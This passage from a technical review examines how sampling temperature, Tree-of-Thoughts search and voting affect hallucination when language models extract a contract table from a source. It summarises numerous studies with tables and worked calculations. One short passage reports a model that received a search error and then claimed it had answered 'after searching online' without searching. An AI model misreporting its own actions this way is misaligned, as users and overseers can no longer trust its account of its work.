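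Coding transcripts is another task with short answers. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) had six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, code 579 segments of online mathematics tutoring using eight labels, such as "Greetings" and "Guiding Feedback". They tested the models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. Two copies of a model discussed each segment, and a third copy decided the label if they could not agree. The prompt included only one segment of the source at a time.

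For all six models, a higher temperature made the two copies less likely to agree initially, but it had much less effect on the final labels. For four models, the team found no significant relationship between temperature and agreement with human coders. For the other two, agreement fell slightly as temperature rose, with odds ratios of 0.85 and 0.88. If those ratios describe a change from T=0 to T=1, agreement fell by nearly two percentage points.

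However, a model can get much worse at recognising when a label applies without these scores falling much, because labels rarely apply. The human coders applied the average label to only about 7.6% of segments, so a program that never applied any label would agree with them on about 92% of decisions. All six models scored lower, between 82% and 90%.

In the same study, the researchers read 150 discussions between copies of one model, OpenHermes, and found that the copies occasionally fabricated source material, referring to parts of the transcript they had not been given. One segment consisted of the words "We found them", but a copy wrote that the tutor was asking whether the student remembered what a factor was. Copies also sometimes misreported the labels from the previous turn. Borchers and colleagues describe the fabrications as rare. The discussions used a temperature of 0.5 or lower,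 so fabrication can occur even at a low temperature. The team did not count fabrications at each temperature, so the study can't show whether a higher temperature would have produced more.

### Tests that do not supply a source

Temperature also made little difference in a much harder test, where the models worked from memory. For *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and continued each conversation for three turns. They prompted the models to cite a source for every factual claim. For the first three subjects, an LLM judge looked up the cited works and checked whether they existed and supported the claims. For programming, it looked for packages and functions that do not exist.

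The team repeated the test on two models at different temperatures, without web search. The table shows the share of claims that contained a hallucination, except for programming, where it shows the share of whole responses that did.

| Subject | GLM-4.7, T=0 | GLM-4.7, T=0.6 | GLM-4.7, T=1 | Claude Opus 4.5, T=0 | Claude Opus 4.5, T=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 67.7% | 64.6% | 69.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
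| Research | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Medicine | 90.9% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Programming | 59.2% | 60.3% | 57.5% | 25.7% | 25.2% |
| Average | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 59.6% |

Neither model's average moved by more than half a point. GLM-4.7's rate on legal questions varied by nearly five points, but it fell and then rose, and the claims came from only 100 conversations, so this may well be chance. When nine claims in ten are already wrong, a higher temperature can't add many more errors, so the programming results for Claude Opus 4.5 are more informative. It hallucinated in only about a quarter of those responses, and the rate did not rise with temperature even though it had plenty of room to.

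Fan and colleagues left Google's Gemini 3 models at their default temperature of 1.0. Google warns that lower values may worsen performance on complex tasks or cause looping, which fits the repetition that Roig measured in other models.

They also cite a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues, which found that setting the temperature to zero did not significantly reduce hallucination when clinical prompts contained a false detail. That experiment tested whether models would challenge an error in the text they were given, whereas a contract table requires them to follow the text. Both findings fit the idea that temperature has little influence on errors a model makes confidently, but neither shows how faithfully a model follows a reliable document.

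### Two studies that found a rise

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HalluDial*, found that models hallucinated more often at higher temperatures, even with the source supplied. They gave each model a short passage of background knowledge and a conversation, and asked for a reply of up to 80 words with no claims unsupported by the passage or conversation. As the temperature rose, the share of replies with a hallucination stayed low and fairly stable at first, then climbed sharply. Even at T=1, the setting used for all the main results, the share ranged from 2.8% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for the small open model Qwen1.5-7B.

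The size of the increase is uncertain because the team's judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, was poor at detecting hallucinations in ordinary model replies. The team had trained it partly on hallucinations that GPT-4 wrote on request, and it classified examples of that kind with 98% accuracy. Its accuracy on ordinary replies was 79%, but about 76% of those replies contained no hallucination, so a judge that approved everything would have done almost as well. Its published scores imply that it caught only about 18% of the hallucinations in ordinary replies and wrongly flagged about 2% of the sound replies. If errors at high temperatures are cruder, and so easier for the judge to recognise, the measured hallucination rate would rise faster than the true rate. An increase is still easy to believe, since enough randomness will eventually spoil any reply.

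Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) also report in *Can Hallucinations Help?* that hallucination increases with temperature, but the effect is small. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the structure of a molecule, written as a string of letters and symbols, and asked it to describe the molecule in plain language. A separate model scored how consistent each description was with a reference description.

| Temperature | Average consistency score |
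|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.93% |
| 0.3 | 7.92% |
| 0.5 | 7.96% |
| 0.7 | 7.73% |
| 0.9 | 6.82% |

The score falls by 1.1 points over the whole temperature range, mostly after 0.7. It is very poor throughout, so the model was writing mostly unsupported descriptions even at the lowest temperature. Another language model, MolT5, wrote the reference descriptions, so some of the inconsistency may come from its errors. The molecule string is also a limited source. It specifies the atoms and bonds, but to describe how the substance behaves, a model has to use chemistry it learned in training.

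### Why the results differ

| Study | Source supplied | What the study measured | Effect of a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roig | Yes, a set of documents | Answers to trap questions, accuracy, endless repetition | Small changes in fabrication and accuracy up to 1, and less repetition |
| Windisch and colleagues | Yes, an abstract | Accuracy and format | Accuracy flat up to 2, with more unreadable answers above 1.5 |
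| Borchers and colleagues | Yes, one segment at a time | Agreement with human labels | Flat or slightly lower up to 1 |
| Fan and colleagues | No | Unsupported claims, nonexistent code | Flat up to 1 |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes, a short passage | A judge's verdict on each reply | Stable, then a sharp rise |
| Yuan and colleagues | Only a molecule string | Consistency with a reference | Slightly worse at 0.9 |

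Differences in the range of temperatures tested probably explain much of the disagreement. Between 0 and 1, nearly every study found no change or a change of only a few points. The sharp rise in *HalluDial* came after a stable stretch, and GPT-4o's output began to deteriorate only above 1.5. The softmax formula predicts this kind of curve, but the threshold depends on how strongly the model favors its top tokens and whether the software discards unlikely ones before sampling.

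Newer models may also tolerate a wider range of temperatures. *HalluDial* tested models from 2023 and the first half of 2024, and the molecule study used a small model from July 2024, while the two models in the *HALLUHARD* temperature test came out in late 2025. Roig gave old and new models the same questions, and the published results tend to fit this explanation. Overall accuracy varied with temperature by 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, but by only 1.3 for GLM 4.5 and Qwen3 235B, from 2025. However, age can't explain the whole pattern, because accuracy stayed flat for GPT-4o, also from 2024, and for most of the small models that labelled tutoring transcripts.

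The form of the answer also matters. Both studies that found more hallucination asked for free prose, where any of the model's dozens of choices can introduce an unsupported detail. The clinical-trial task asked for a single number, and the tutoring task asked for a list of yes-or-no labels. *HALLUHARD* is an exception, since its answers were long and its rates did not rise, though on two of its four subjects they were already near the maximum.

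The choice of measure determines which of these errors a study can detect. A trap question mostly tests whether the answer begins with something like "Unknown" or with an invented detail. If a model strongly favours one of these openings, a temperature of 1 will seldom change the outcome. A judge that reads the whole reply can catch an error anywhere in it. An accuracy score can't distinguish invented details from misplaced facts.

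None of the studies that supplied a source required verbatim quotes with clause numbers. The case for using T=0 for that part of the contract table therefore still rests on the probability calculations, which show the clearest advantage for low temperatures in quotes.

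## How Tree-of-Thoughts works and where unsupported content can enter

Temperature changes how the software picks each token. Tree-of-Thoughts works on longer pieces of text, such as a line of arithmetic or a list of obligations, and lets the software discard a piece that looks wrong before the model builds on it. Yao and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as an extension of chain-of-thought, which follows a single line of reasoning.

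### The algorithm

To set up a tree, a developer has to decide four things:

1. How to split the task. Each step (a "thought") should be short enough for the model to write several versions of it, but long enough for an evaluator to judge.
2. How to generate candidates. The software can send the same prompt several times and sample a different continuation each time, or ask for a list of different next steps in one call.
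3. How to score them. The evaluator can rate each candidate separately, for instance as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or compare all the candidates and vote for the most promising.
4. How to search. Breadth-first search extends every surviving branch by one step, scores the new candidates and keeps the best few. Depth-first search follows the best candidate until the branch finishes or the evaluator judges it hopeless, then backtracks to an earlier step and tries the next candidate there.

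Backtracking helps only if something reveals the mistake. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) point out in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* that depth-first search can commit to a bad first step, reach a complete but wrong answer and stop. They compared depth-first search with a search that could switch to any unfinished branch at any time. On a logic test that asks for a proof from a set of rules, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got the whole proof right 49.0% of the time with depth-first search and 70.4% with the more flexible search.

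### Why it worked on the Game of 24

The best-known result comes from a puzzle in which the player gets four whole numbers from 1 to 13 and has to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number once. Yao and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 4% of the games with chain-of-thought and 74% with Tree-of-Thoughts. GPT-4 is now a very old model, but the reasons for the improvement still matter.

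With 1, 2, 3 and 4, a player can add 1 and 3 (leaving 2, 4 and 4), add 2 and 4 (leaving 4 and 6), and multiply 4 by 6 to get 24. If the player instead starts with 4 − 3, the remaining numbers are 1, 1 and 2, which can't make more than 4. An evaluator can recognise this dead end after one move, because the rest of the game depends only on the three remaining numbers.

Good early moves are also rare. In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three open models propose moves, and fewer than a quarter of the first and second moves could still lead to 24. A method that commits to the first move it generates will therefore usually fail.

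A contract table differs in both respects. Most obligations in a short contract are easy to find, so there is less to gain from exploring, and a false step doesn't lead to a dead end. If the first step of a tree adds an invented duty to hold insurance, later steps can give it a clause number and a fluent quote. The finished row will then look as complete as the others, and only comparing it with the contract will reveal the error.

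Tree-of-Thoughts also depends on the model that proposes the steps. With Llama 3 8B as the generator, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that it solved at most 1.9% of games, against 2.3% for a direct prompt. With the 70B version, it solved up to 33.8%, against 10.4% for chain-of-thought. The evaluator can only choose from what the generator produces, so if no candidate mentions the duty to send inspection reports, the search cannot restore it.

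### Three methods with one name

People use "Tree-of-Thoughts" for at least three procedures that require very different amounts of computation. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (2024) distinguishes trees that fit inside a single prompt or reply from trees that span several of them.

Yao and colleagues' method runs a search over many separate model calls. Suppose a tree for the lift contract has three steps, generates five candidates from each surviving branch and keeps the best two branches at each step. It generates 5 candidates at the first step and 10 at each of the next two, which takes 25 calls at one call per candidate. Scoring each candidate once takes another 25, and a final call to write the table brings the total to 51. Some systems score each candidate three times to reduce noise, which would raise the total to 101.

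A much simpler procedure, which researchers usually call re-ranking or best-of-n, generates several complete answers and then chooses one, with no intermediate steps to prune. Generating five complete tables and choosing between them in one call takes six calls. A real tree can differ only slightly from this. For a creative-writing task, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *T² of Thoughts*, had the model write five plans and vote on them five times, then write five passages and vote on those five times. That makes 20 calls, but the tree is only two steps deep.

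The simplest version is a single prompt. In *Using Tree-of-Thought Prompting to boost ChatGPT's reasoning* (May 2023), the developer Dave Hulbert asked ChatGPT to imagine three experts who each write down one step of their thinking, share it with the group and then move on to the next step. Any expert who notices a mistake leaves. With this prompt, ChatGPT 3.5 correctly answered a question it had previously got wrong, about where a ball had fallen out of a cup. Hulbert warned that he had not tested the prompt extensively and that the prompt lacks several components of the full method. Prompting Guide's *Tree of Thoughts (ToT)* nevertheless presents it on the same page as the original search method, which may be why people confuse the two.

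| Method | Calls for the lift contract | Are the candidates independent? | Can it drop a bad step early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over three steps | 51 | Mostly, though branches can share earlier steps | Yes |
| Five complete tables and one choice | 6 | Yes | No |
| Imagined experts in one prompt | 1 | No | Only by writing that the step was wrong |

The lack of independence matters most for the imagined experts. One model writes all three parts in a single stream of text, and each "expert" contribution becomes input for the next. In Hulbert's example, two of the experts gave wrong locations at first and then changed their answers to agree with the others. That happened to produce the right answer, but agreement of this kind is much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate calls. (Some multi-expert methods do generate the responses separately. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025),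 in *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models*, describe one that combines independent responses from several roles.)

### One tree on the lift contract

Suppose the three-step tree first lists the obligations in plain words, then adds clause numbers, then adds quotes. A final call turns the winning branch into a table. Below are three possible candidates from the first step, with scores out of 10 from two possible evaluators, made up for illustration.

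| Candidate list | Score for how complete and professional it looks | Score after checking each item against the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, attend breakdowns, send reports, pay invoices | 7 | 10 |
| The same four, plus hold liability insurance | 9 | 6 |
| Inspect, attend breakdowns, pay invoices | 5 | 7 |

An evaluator that rewards plausibility picks the list with the fabrication, because real lift contracts usually require insurance. Developers can easily build such an evaluator by accident if they ask for the "best" or "most thorough" list without including the contract in the scoring prompt.

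At the second step, the model has to match each obligation to a clause. If the prompt contains only the list from the first step, the model can only guess the clause numbers, which is likely to produce misaligned links. Leaving out the source saves a lot of money, because sending a 100,000-token file with all 51 calls means processing 5.1 million tokens of input. A developer may therefore send the source only once and have later steps work from the model's notes. The model then treats any mistake in those notes as source material in every later step.

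Discarded branches can also affect the result. Suppose the evaluator correctly rejects the insurance duty, but the software keeps every candidate in one long conversation. The words "liability insurance" are still in the input when the model writes the next step. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong solutions in the context pull later reasoning towards similar errors, even when the context explicitly marks them as wrong. Extra training and cleaning up the context each recovered only part of the lost performance. The study concerned reasoning problems, so the effect on copying from a contract may be smaller. A real search can avoid the problem by giving each call only the history of its own branch, but the imagined-experts prompt can't, because every expert's mistakes stay in the text.

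Even correct notes make the input longer. The lift contract has 73 words, and the reasoning about it could easily run to several hundred, so most of what the model processes at the third step might be text it generated itself. In Roig's tests, most models fabricated more when the documents were longer. But those tests lengthened the source, not the reasoning, and used tens of thousands of tokens, so length alone probably does little harm when the tree is applied to a short contract. It could do more harm with a file of several hundred pages.

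At the third step, the evaluator scores each row and the software combines these scores into one score for the branch. Suppose one branch has four rows that score 9 and a fabricated insurance row that scores 2, while another has four rows that all score 7. Averaging selects the first branch (7.6 against 7), despite the fabrication. Using each branch's lowest score instead selects the second (7 against 2). *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists this lowest-score rule as the typical choice for tasks that retrieve information from documents. It also warns that scores for such tasks are fragile when the evaluator is noisy.

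The final rewrite is easy to overlook because it comes after all the scoring. The model may tidy up a quote, changing "within four hours of a reported breakdown" to "within four hours of a breakdown", or it may drop a row or produce JSON that no program can read. The Game of 24 has a similar last step, in which the model must merge three equations into one expression. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that smaller models often failed here by repeating the worked examples in their prompt. In a contract table, the same failure would put a genuine quote from the example contract into the table for the lift contract. If an earlier step has already found the exact quote, it is safest to have ordinary software copy it into the table.

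### What happens when an evaluator chooses between five answers

Generating more candidates gives more chances for a good answer, but also more chances for a fabrication. Suppose each of five complete tables has a 10% chance of containing a fabrication, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the five contains one is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

Users see only the chosen table, so this does not mean that 41% of them receive a fabrication. If the software chooses at random, the chosen table contains a fabrication 10% of the time, the same as if the model had written only one.

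Suppose an evaluator is twice as likely to pick a given table with a fabrication as a given clean one. When exactly one of the five tables has a fabrication, which happens 33% of the time, the chance of picking it is 2/6 instead of 1/5. Across all possible cases, the chance of picking a table with a fabrication is about 16%. If the evaluator is instead half as likely to pick a given table with a fabrication as a given clean one, that chance falls to about 6%.

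| Evaluator | Picks the clean table from a pair in which one has a fabrication | Final table contains a fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks a table with a fabrication, if there is one | 0% | 41% |
| Gives tables with fabrications double weight | 33% | 16% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 10% |
| Gives them half weight | 67% | 6% |
| Gives them one-ninth of the weight | 90% | 1.5% |
| Detects every fabrication | 100% | 0.001% |

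Whether branching helps therefore depends on the evaluator. Extra candidates do harm if the evaluator is bad. For example, if it always picks a table with a fabrication whenever there is one, going from five candidates to ten raises the final rate from 41% to 65%. Wei and colleagues describe the same pattern in real systems, where more search can lower accuracy if the scores are only weakly related to correctness. With a mildly good evaluator, extra candidates soon stop helping. At half weight, even an unlimited number of candidates would only reduce the rate from 5.8% to 5.3%.

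Assuming that fabrications occur independently across the five tables overstates the benefit of branching. If a fabrication comes from something the model consistently gets wrong, it may appear in all five tables or in none. If all of the 10% risk is of this kind, the final rate stays at 10% even with a perfect evaluator, because whenever one table contains the fabrication, the others do too. If half of the risk is of this kind, a perfect evaluator leaves about 5%. This is a serious limitation for work with documents, because Pawar and colleagues found that when a model hallucinated about financial passages, all the sampled answers often fell into one group.

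### How good evaluators are

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured something very close to the middle column of the table. They gave evaluators pairs of programs, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one got the higher score. The tasks were school mathematics and turning questions into database queries. The second is closer to grounded generation because the query has to fit a supplied database. The team measured whether the programs gave correct results, not whether they contained fabrications.

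| Evaluator | Database queries (two sets) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 54%, 45% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67%, 64% | 72% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77%, 76% | 94% |

The smallest model did no better than chance. Current models are presumably much better, but the comparison between tasks is still useful because the same evaluator can be excellent at checking arithmetic and mediocre at checking a query against a database.

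The team also simulated evaluators of different accuracy by reversing some of the correct scores. When the accuracy setting was 80% or lower, tree search did worse than choosing between complete programs. It overtook the simpler method only at about 90%, and it was at least 10 to 20 times slower. Their version completed each partial program several times before scoring it, which explains much of the slowdown. They tried scoring partial programs directly, but models struggled to do so.

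The threshold is probably high partly because a tree relies on the evaluator repeatedly. If the right branch survives each choice 80% of the time, it survives three choices in a row only 51% of the time. At 90%, it survives all three 73% of the time. Keeping more than one branch only partly offsets this effect.

Chen, Wang and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the generator matters more than the evaluator. In the Game of 24, a 70-billion-parameter generator had a success rate of 10.8% with a 2-billion-parameter evaluator (almost the same as chain-of-thought), 33.4% with an 8-billion one and 33.8% with a 70-billion one. Evaluator quality therefore mattered a great deal up to a point, which a fairly small model can reach in a number puzzle. This makes the two studies compatible. A contract table seems closer to the database task, because the evaluator must check meaning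 against a source.

Outside information can make an evaluator much more accurate. When Chen, White and colleagues ran the programs and showed the evaluators the results, accuracy rose by up to 30 points on database queries and 8 points on mathematics. For a contract, the equivalent would be to search the text for each quote and tell the evaluator whether it is there. Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best when a program can reliably verify the final answer, with reported gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding, and that it adds little to open-ended writing. A contract table falls between these cases, because a program can verify the quotes but not the obligations.

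### Temperature inside the tree

A tree that samples its candidates separately needs a temperature above zero, because otherwise they would be nearly identical. But sampling can make each candidate worse than the greedy answer, and the evaluator has to make up for this before branching helps. Suppose a greedy table contains a fabrication 8% of the time and a sampled one 15%. If the evaluator chooses from five sampled tables, and is half as likely to pick any given table with a fabrication as any given one without, its choice will contain a fabrication 9% of the time, slightly more often than the greedy table. Most of the experiments that gave the model a source found only small differences between temperatures of 0 and 1, so sampling probably does much less harm usually than in this example. But Chen, White and colleagues, who sampled at 0.6, found that the evaluator had to be about 80% accurate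 before all of their methods, including tree search, beat greedy decoding on database queries.

The temperature can vary between stages of the tree. A developer could generate candidates at T=0.7, then use T=0 for scoring and for the final table, where variety has no benefit.

Cai and colleagues changed the temperature during the search. Their rule is

T_n = T_(n−1) + a × (own best − x_n) + b × (overall best − x_n),

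where x_n is the evaluator's score for the current step, "own best" is the highest earlier score in the same tree, and "overall best" is the highest in any tree. In the Game of 24, both a and b were 0.1, so a disappointing step raised the temperature and made the next step more exploratory. In creative writing, both were −0.005, so a disappointing step lowered it. If the best plan so far had scored 80 out of 100 and the current one 60, the temperature would fall from 0.7 to 0.5.

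For the Game of 24, the paper reports a GPT-4 success rate of 80% with this rule. For an ordinary tree, it reports 74% in a table and 72% in the text. With 50 games, that is a difference of three or four games, which could easily be chance. The writing results are a little stronger. Human readers preferred the new method's passages in 20 of 50 pairs and the ordinary tree's in 9, with the rest about equal. Neither task involved a source document. Because the signs were opposite, the study also gives no general rule for whether to raise or lower the temperature when a step scores badly.

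Pendurkar and Sharon studied a different temperature, one that affects which branch the search extends next. Their method needs no separate evaluator. It calculates a cost for each branch,

cost = number of steps / probability of the branch,

and extends the cheapest one. Suppose the leading branch has a probability of 0.8 at every step and there is one alternative at the start, with a probability of 0.2. The leading branch costs 1.25 after one step, 3.1 after two and 5.9 after three. The alternative costs 5, so the search follows the leading branch for two steps and then tries the alternative. A low temperature in this calculation pushes the 0.8 towards 1 and the search never switches. A high temperature brings the two probabilities closer together and the search switches sooner.

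The team kept the temperature for generating steps at 0.8 and varied only the temperature for ranking branches. They tested a small Llama model on block-stacking puzzles, with up to 20 seconds per puzzle.

| Ranking temperature | Puzzles solved within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 8.5% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 10.5% to 12% |
| 2.0 | About 2.1% |

The published percentages are consistent with a set of 84 puzzles, so the gap between 8.5% and 12% would be only about three puzzles. The drop at temperature 2.0 is more convincing. For text tied to a source, the larger concern is that a branch's probability is a kind of plausibility score. If the model assigns high probability to the wrong response time, this method ranks the wrong branch first at every temperature.

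Raising the temperature is also an inefficient way to get different candidates. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) generated eight responses to each of a set of creative-writing prompts and counted how many were meaningfully different. An ordinary tree averaged 1.97 different responses at T=0.5 and 2.78 at T=1. The team's own method, which starts each branch with a different piece of text chosen to steer it in a particular direction, averaged 4.24 at T=0.5. An automatic judge also rated its responses higher than those from the ordinary tree at the higher temperature.

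These were stories and similar texts with no source, where variety is itself a goal. In a contract table, variety is useful only if it helps the system find a missing obligation or a better match. A developer could still borrow the idea by having one branch start with the Contractor's duties, another with the Client's and a third with every sentence that contains "shall". The branches would then differ even at T=0, and the system would not have to sample the quotes at a high temperature.

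## What experiments show about elaborate prompts

Elaborate prompts sometimes reduce hallucination and sometimes make it much worse, even when the model has the source. In a large study of generated software tests, a prompt with three imagined experts doubled the share of test files that compiled, while a plainer Tree-of-Thoughts prompt did slightly worse than a direct request. In a study of clinical notes, a workflow that began with a chain-of-thought step produced about six times as many serious hallucinations as a single structured prompt.

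A limited search of work on interview coding and requirements tracing found no experiment that varied both Tree-of-Thoughts and temperature while a model linked text to source passages. The closest studies each cover part of that combination.

### Linking requirements to other documents

In *Classifier or Prompt* (2025), GPT-4o linked software requirements to provisions of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The researchers wrote a prompt with a role, instructions, context, constraints and examples, and ran it at temperatures of 0 and 0.5 with five random seeds. They compared it with baseline prompts at their best reported settings. Because the researchers varied the temperature for only one prompt, the experiment can't show whether temperature matters more with an elaborate prompt than with a plain one.

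Masoudifard and colleagues' earlier tracing system, which used Tree-of-Thoughts, also ran on GPT-4o. Alturayeif and colleagues report that it did significantly better than ordinary retrieval methods, particularly at finding requirements that broke a regulation. But the system combined Tree-of-Thoughts with chain-of-thought, worked examples and a new way of retrieving regulatory text, so Tree-of-Thoughts may have contributed little to the improvement.

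Alturayeif and colleagues tried simpler changes for their own system, TraceLLM. They reworded the prompt, added a role and domain knowledge, and compared several ways of choosing worked examples, using eight models and four datasets. They picked the prompts on one part of the data and tested them on another. An earlier study had tested its prompts on the same pairs used to write them, which tends to overstate how well prompts work. TraceLLM beat earlier methods, and choosing varied examples while taking their true and false labels into account worked particularly well.

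The score behind that result, F2, can hide misaligned links. It combines precision (P) and recall (R) as

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

which gives recall more weight. A prompt with 50% precision and 70% recall scores 0.65. One with 40% precision and 90% recall scores 0.72, although the share of its links that are false has risen from 50% to 60%. This is reasonable when people review every suggested link, as Alturayeif and colleagues intend, because deleting a false link is easier than finding a missing one. It is a poor guide for a contract table that nobody will check.

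Chain-of-thought has had mixed results in tracing. Alturayeif and colleagues cite a study by Hey and colleagues in which it beat simpler classification prompts. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) tested explanations of links, which is closer to asking for a supporting quote. ChatGPT and DeepSeek explained how project goals and issues related to discussions on Zulip, a chat platform, and each explanation received separate scores for correctness and grounding in evidence. For goals, chain-of-thought improved both models' explanations. For issues, it helped DeepSeek slightly but lowered ChatGPT's average score from 4.35 to 4.11 and its evidence score from 4.34 to 4.12. These differences are small, but ChatGPT's results moved in opposite directions on two versions of nearly the same task.

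### Five answers and a choice

The most informative experiment that varies both prompt and temperature is in *Investigating the Role of Prompting and External Tools in Hallucination Rates* (Barkley and van der Merwe, 2024). Barkley and van der Merwe gave a small model, Llama 3 8B, 1,319 school maths problems at three temperatures. They supplied no source and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, so the results are about accuracy. The table shows the average number of wrong answers over three runs.

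| Method | Calls per problem | T=0.2 | T=0.5 | T=0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 1 | 288 | 302 | 324 |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | 326 | 338 | 381 |
| "Tree-of-Thoughts" | 6 | 273 | 289 | 317 |
| Self-consistency, direct answers | 5 | 229 | 214 | 199 |
| Self-consistency, chain-of-thought answers | 5 | 234 | 212 | 230 |
| Debate between two copies | About 3.5 | 271 | 267 | 270 |

The "Tree-of-Thoughts" method in this experiment was best-of-n. It generated five complete chain-of-thought solutions and used a sixth call to choose the one with the best reasoning, so the experiment did not test pruning.

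Chain-of-thought did worse than the direct prompt at every temperature, which is surprising for maths. But the direct prompt left the model free to show its working, so both prompts allowed reasoning. Barkley and van der Merwe suggest that requiring steps in a set format made the task harder for such a small model. They discarded answers that a program could not read and tried again, so the table leaves out most format failures.

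They ran no significance tests, because three runs per setting would have given them little power. A rough estimate from the number of problems puts the standard error of a difference between two temperatures at about 20 wrong answers, assuming the problems are independent and the repeat runs add no information. The tree's increase of 44 is about twice that, and the fall of 30 for self-consistency on direct answers is about one and a half times that. Every setting used the same problems, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller. The changes in self-consistency's results on chain-of-thought answers (234, 212, 230) look like noise.

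### Why voting gained from a higher temperature

Tree-of-Thoughts and self-consistency both started from five chain-of-thought solutions and differed only in how they chose the final answer, so comparing them is a fair test of the selection method.

| Wrong answers avoided, compared with one chain-of-thought answer | T=0.2 | T=0.5 | T=0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses the best of five | 53 | 50 | 64 |
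| The most frequent of five wins | 92 | 126 | 151 |

Single answers got worse as the temperature rose, with 55 more errors at 0.8 than at 0.2. Voting made up for all of that loss, while the evaluator made up for only about a fifth of it.

Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 18 and five samples give 18, 18, 24, 9 and 31. The answer 18 wins even though most of the samples are wrong. If each sample is right 40% of the time and no two wrong answers ever match, 18 wins whenever at least two samples are right, which happens 66% of the time. If the wrong answers are always the same, 18 wins only when at least three samples are right, which happens 32% of the time. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, so a mistake that would have appeared five times at T=0.2 may appear only twice at T=0.8.

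An evaluator that reads the solutions does not benefit automatically in this way, because it has to identify the sound one. Here the evaluator was the same small model that had written the unsound ones. If it also ran at the higher temperature, its choices would have become more random too.

The advantage of voting mostly disappeared on general-knowledge questions. Of 1,000 trivia questions, the direct prompt got 383 wrong at T=0.2 and self-consistency got 381 wrong. At T=0.8 the figures were 400 and 384. For most questions, the five samples were either all right or all wrong, so voting could not change the result. Finding a deadline in a contract is probably more like trivia than maths, because it involves little reasoning that could go wrong in different ways. Pawar and colleagues' study of financial summaries supports this, since all the sampled answers often agreed on a hallucination.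 A vote on a contract table would also have to work field by field, since two descriptions of the same obligation rarely match word for word.

Disagreement between samples was more useful as a reason to withhold an answer. Barkley and van der Merwe tested a system that gave no answer if any of its five samples conflicted. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 cut its wrong trivia answers from 246 to 100, but its right answers also fell from 574 to 471. In a contract table, the same rule would replace some hallucinations with blank cells, but it would also leave out some real obligations.

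One of the trivia prompts included web search results, which served as a kind of source. With this prompt, the model gave 324 wrong answers at T=0.2 and 341 at T=0.8. Adding the search results removed about 60 to 70 errors at each temperature, while raising the temperature added fewer than 20. The study checked answers against an answer key, not against the search results, so an answer could count as right even if the supplied text didn't support it.

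More elaborate methods did not reliably do better. In a test on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, one call criticised the model's answer and another revised it. At T=0.8, this increased wrong answers from 333 to 383 out of about 1,000, apparently because the model often revised its answer to fit mistaken criticism. In a separate test with web search and other tools, a model tried to look something up, got an error message, and then gave a plausible answer (kelp) "after searching online", although it had made no online search.

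### Other experiments that vary prompt and temperature

*MTMT* (2024) describes a more genuine tree, in which GPT-4o mini builds up to 30 connected thoughts using several modes of thinking. At a temperature of 0, the method improved on direct answers by 5.2% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and by 3.1% on a set of hard science questions. As the temperature rose, accuracy fell significantly, eventually below that of direct answers, so the team used 0 for its other experiments. This is further evidence that sampling errors can build up in a tree faster than the search removes them, but again the tests provided no source text and did not count hallucinations separately.

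In *Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination* (2026), Kabakuş tested three small open models on TruthfulQA with a plain prompt, a few-shot prompt, and one that told the model to admit when it did not know. A two-way analysis of variance, which separates the individual effects of prompt and temperature from the effect of combining them, showed that the choice of prompt significantly affected accuracy in all three models, while temperature had a comparatively minor effect.

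That conclusion is plausible, but the measurements support it only weakly. Kabakuş scored answers by exact match, word overlap and similarity of meaning, and did not count hallucinations. The few-shot prompt scored highest on word overlap, but its average was only 0.19 out of 1. Worked examples show a model how long an answer should be and how to phrase it, which can raise word overlap without making the answer more truthful.

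Some studies change the prompt and the temperature together. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026), the Tree-of-Thoughts prompt had the model extract relevant phrases from an article and then choose a category. The software sampled at T=0.8 to get different candidates and accepted those that scored at least 3 out of 5. The experiments with other prompts used deterministic decoding. Any difference in accuracy between the tree prompt and a plain prompt could therefore come from the prompt, the temperature or both.

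### Trees that cannot go back

Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026), in *MYOPIA*, tested a stricter kind of tree for labelling images. The model answered a fixed series of questions about a picture, and each answer ruled out some of the possible labels until one remained. Unlike Tree-of-Thoughts, the method followed only one path and could not return to an earlier question. They compared it with a direct prompt that listed all the labels, using three models and four sets of images.

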